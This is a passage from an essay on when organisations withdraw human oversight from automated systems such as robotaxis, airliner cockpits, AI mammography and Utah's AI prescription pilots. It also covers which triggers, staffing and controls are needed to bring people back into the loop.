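Robotaxi companies also withdrew people by stage in 2026, but with less public evidence. In January, Elon Musk announced that Tesla was running robotaxis in Austin with no monitor in the car. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) reported that other cars carrying monitors were following them. Unless a monitor in a following car can stop the robotaxi remotely, they can record a failure and help afterwards, but not prevent a crash. This is closer to reviewing the machine's work than to monitoring it, though it is a reasonable intermediate step if the car no longer needs emergency rescue. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

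Two other companies removed safety drivers late in the year, both in limited areas. Motional had carried Uber customers in Las Vegas with a safety driver since March. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that the companies announced driverless rides on 2 December. The cars serve the downtown district, certain pick-up points on the Strip and some popular shopping and entertainment areas. Passengers can contact support staff in the city.

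Nuro removed the driver from its tests in the San Francisco Bay Area in November but kept safety operators behind the wheel in Houston. Its employees will ride first, and the public launch has slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Treating each city separately makes sense for the same reason that Utah now counts each group of drugs separately.

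Outsiders can't easily judge whether these companies had enough evidence. Utah publishes its agreements and some results, but most robotaxi companies don't report their mileage, as the IIHS complained in ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

The same article reports a change that is harder to reverse. On 30 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles with no steering wheel, once Zoox has state and local approval. The agency has also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had offered promises without data.

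Nobody on board a Zoox can take over the driving because the vehicle has no manual controls. Waymo's cars still have steering wheels, so the company could put specialists back in the driver's seat for freeway testing. If Zoox needed to bring people back, it would have to rely on remote staff, stop the service, or use a different vehicle. Removing the controls may be justified when a person would rarely use them well, but the company needs stronger evidence than it would need to leave the driver's seat empty.

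### Why airliners kept two pilots

Aircraft makers proposed that one pilot could fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wanted proof before allowing this, so it studied whether the arrangement could be as safe as the current practice of keeping two pilots on duty. That is a demanding baseline because two-pilot airliners already crash very rarely.

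As part of the study, researchers put pilots in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 and assessed their workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and when equipment failed. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA concluded in 2025 that "an equivalent level of safety" could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as a pilot becoming incapacitated, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

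The sleeping pilot would be a weak backup in an emergency. They would have to wake up, reach the seat and understand the problem, and the crew of Air France flight 447 had only a few minutes to deal with theirs. If the pilot on duty fell asleep too, someone or something else would first have to notice.

EASA decided that the people proposing to fly with one pilot in the cruise had to show that it was as safe as flying with two, and that they couldn't yet do so. It did not show that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. Requiring such proof can delay a harmless change, but I think it is the right approach for airliners, where the existing system works very well and the main benefit of the change is lower staffing costs.

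### When people should come back

An organisation should decide what will trigger people's return to the loop before it withdraws anyone, because afterwards it will have reasons to explain away a bad month. The table lists five triggers and how far people need to return for each.

| Trigger | Where people return | How long they stay |
|---|---|---|
| Failures exceed a preset limit | The kind of work that is failing | Until a new run of cases meets the limit |
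| Conditions change | Only the new conditions | Until the machine has a record there |
| The supplier makes a major update | Any work the update could affect | Until tests and a period of review go well |
| A redundant component fails | The affected machine | Until somebody repairs it |
| An incident has no known cause | Everything that might share the cause | Until investigators find it |

A preset limit on failures has to allow for chance. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 jobs a month and its owner accepts one failure in 1,000, or about ten a month. If people return whenever there are 16 or more failures in a month, they will return needlessly about once every 20 months. If the failure rate doubles, there is an 84% chance that failures will reach this limit in the first month. Raising the limit to 20 reduces needless returns to about one in 24 years, but the chance of noticing a doubled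 failure rate within a month falls to 53%. The lower limit is better if a needless return does little harm.

The limit also has to be strict enough to detect a serious decline. In the MASAI trial, the AI group had to find just over three cancers per 1,000 women to pass the safety check. Standard reading found 5.1, so the AI group could have found 40% fewer cancers and still passed. It found far more than the limit required, but a screening programme that used the same limit permanently could get much worse before anyone had to act.

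An update should trigger more human review even when it seems to be an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the mammography software used in MASAI with a newer version. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital can repeat this kind of test on old mammograms before it installs an update. But old mammograms can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores, so the hospital should also review more cases for a while after the change.

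Loss of redundancy is the simplest trigger to automate, because a voting system can detect when one channel repeatedly differs from the others. The machine should report the failure and either stop safely or alert a person who has time to act.

A monthly count is too slow for serious incidents. Utah has a stricter rule for newer pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions, such as mild acne. Companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors immediately resume full review. The event may prove unrelated to the software, but a temporary return to full review does much less harm than repeating a mistake on hundreds of patients.

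### What a return requires

An organisation can bring people back into the loop only if it still has enough of them. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support did 44% less reading. A screening programme that cut its staff to match would need about 80% more reading capacity to restore two readers for every woman, and it could not train new breast radiologists in a few weeks.

Skills may disappear more slowly, and so less noticeably. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone in the AI group, and 12 of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. A programme with far fewer readings has less work for training their successors. It may eventually struggle to find enough experienced people for the single readings, let alone for a return to double reading. Reserving some cases for trainees would take time but keep that return possible.

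Utah's prescription pilots would have a similar problem on a large scale. If a company handled 10,000 renewals a month, passed 28% to doctors and had doctors check a tenth of the rest, its doctors would see 3,520 cases a month. An incident that brought back full review would immediately nearly triple their work. Returning only one group of drugs to full review would be much easier, which is another advantage of keeping separate records for each group.

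Stopping the machine can be unsafe. If a robotaxi company suspends its service, passengers can find another way home, but a patient who is running out of heart medicine still needs somebody to renew the prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side end the arrangement at any time, for any reason. In it, Doctronic justifies the pilot by saying that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. If the pilot ended, patients would have to go back to the doctors whose shortage was the reason for using the software.

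People also need the means to act, such as a steering wheel and brakes in a car, or access to the original records, permission to overrule the software and a way to process a case without it in an office. Companies tend to remove these things because they seem useless while the machine is working well. The original decision to withdraw people should account for the cost of keeping them. A clinic can test its arrangements by returning one group of drugs to full review for a day, without warning the staff, and measuring how long patients wait.
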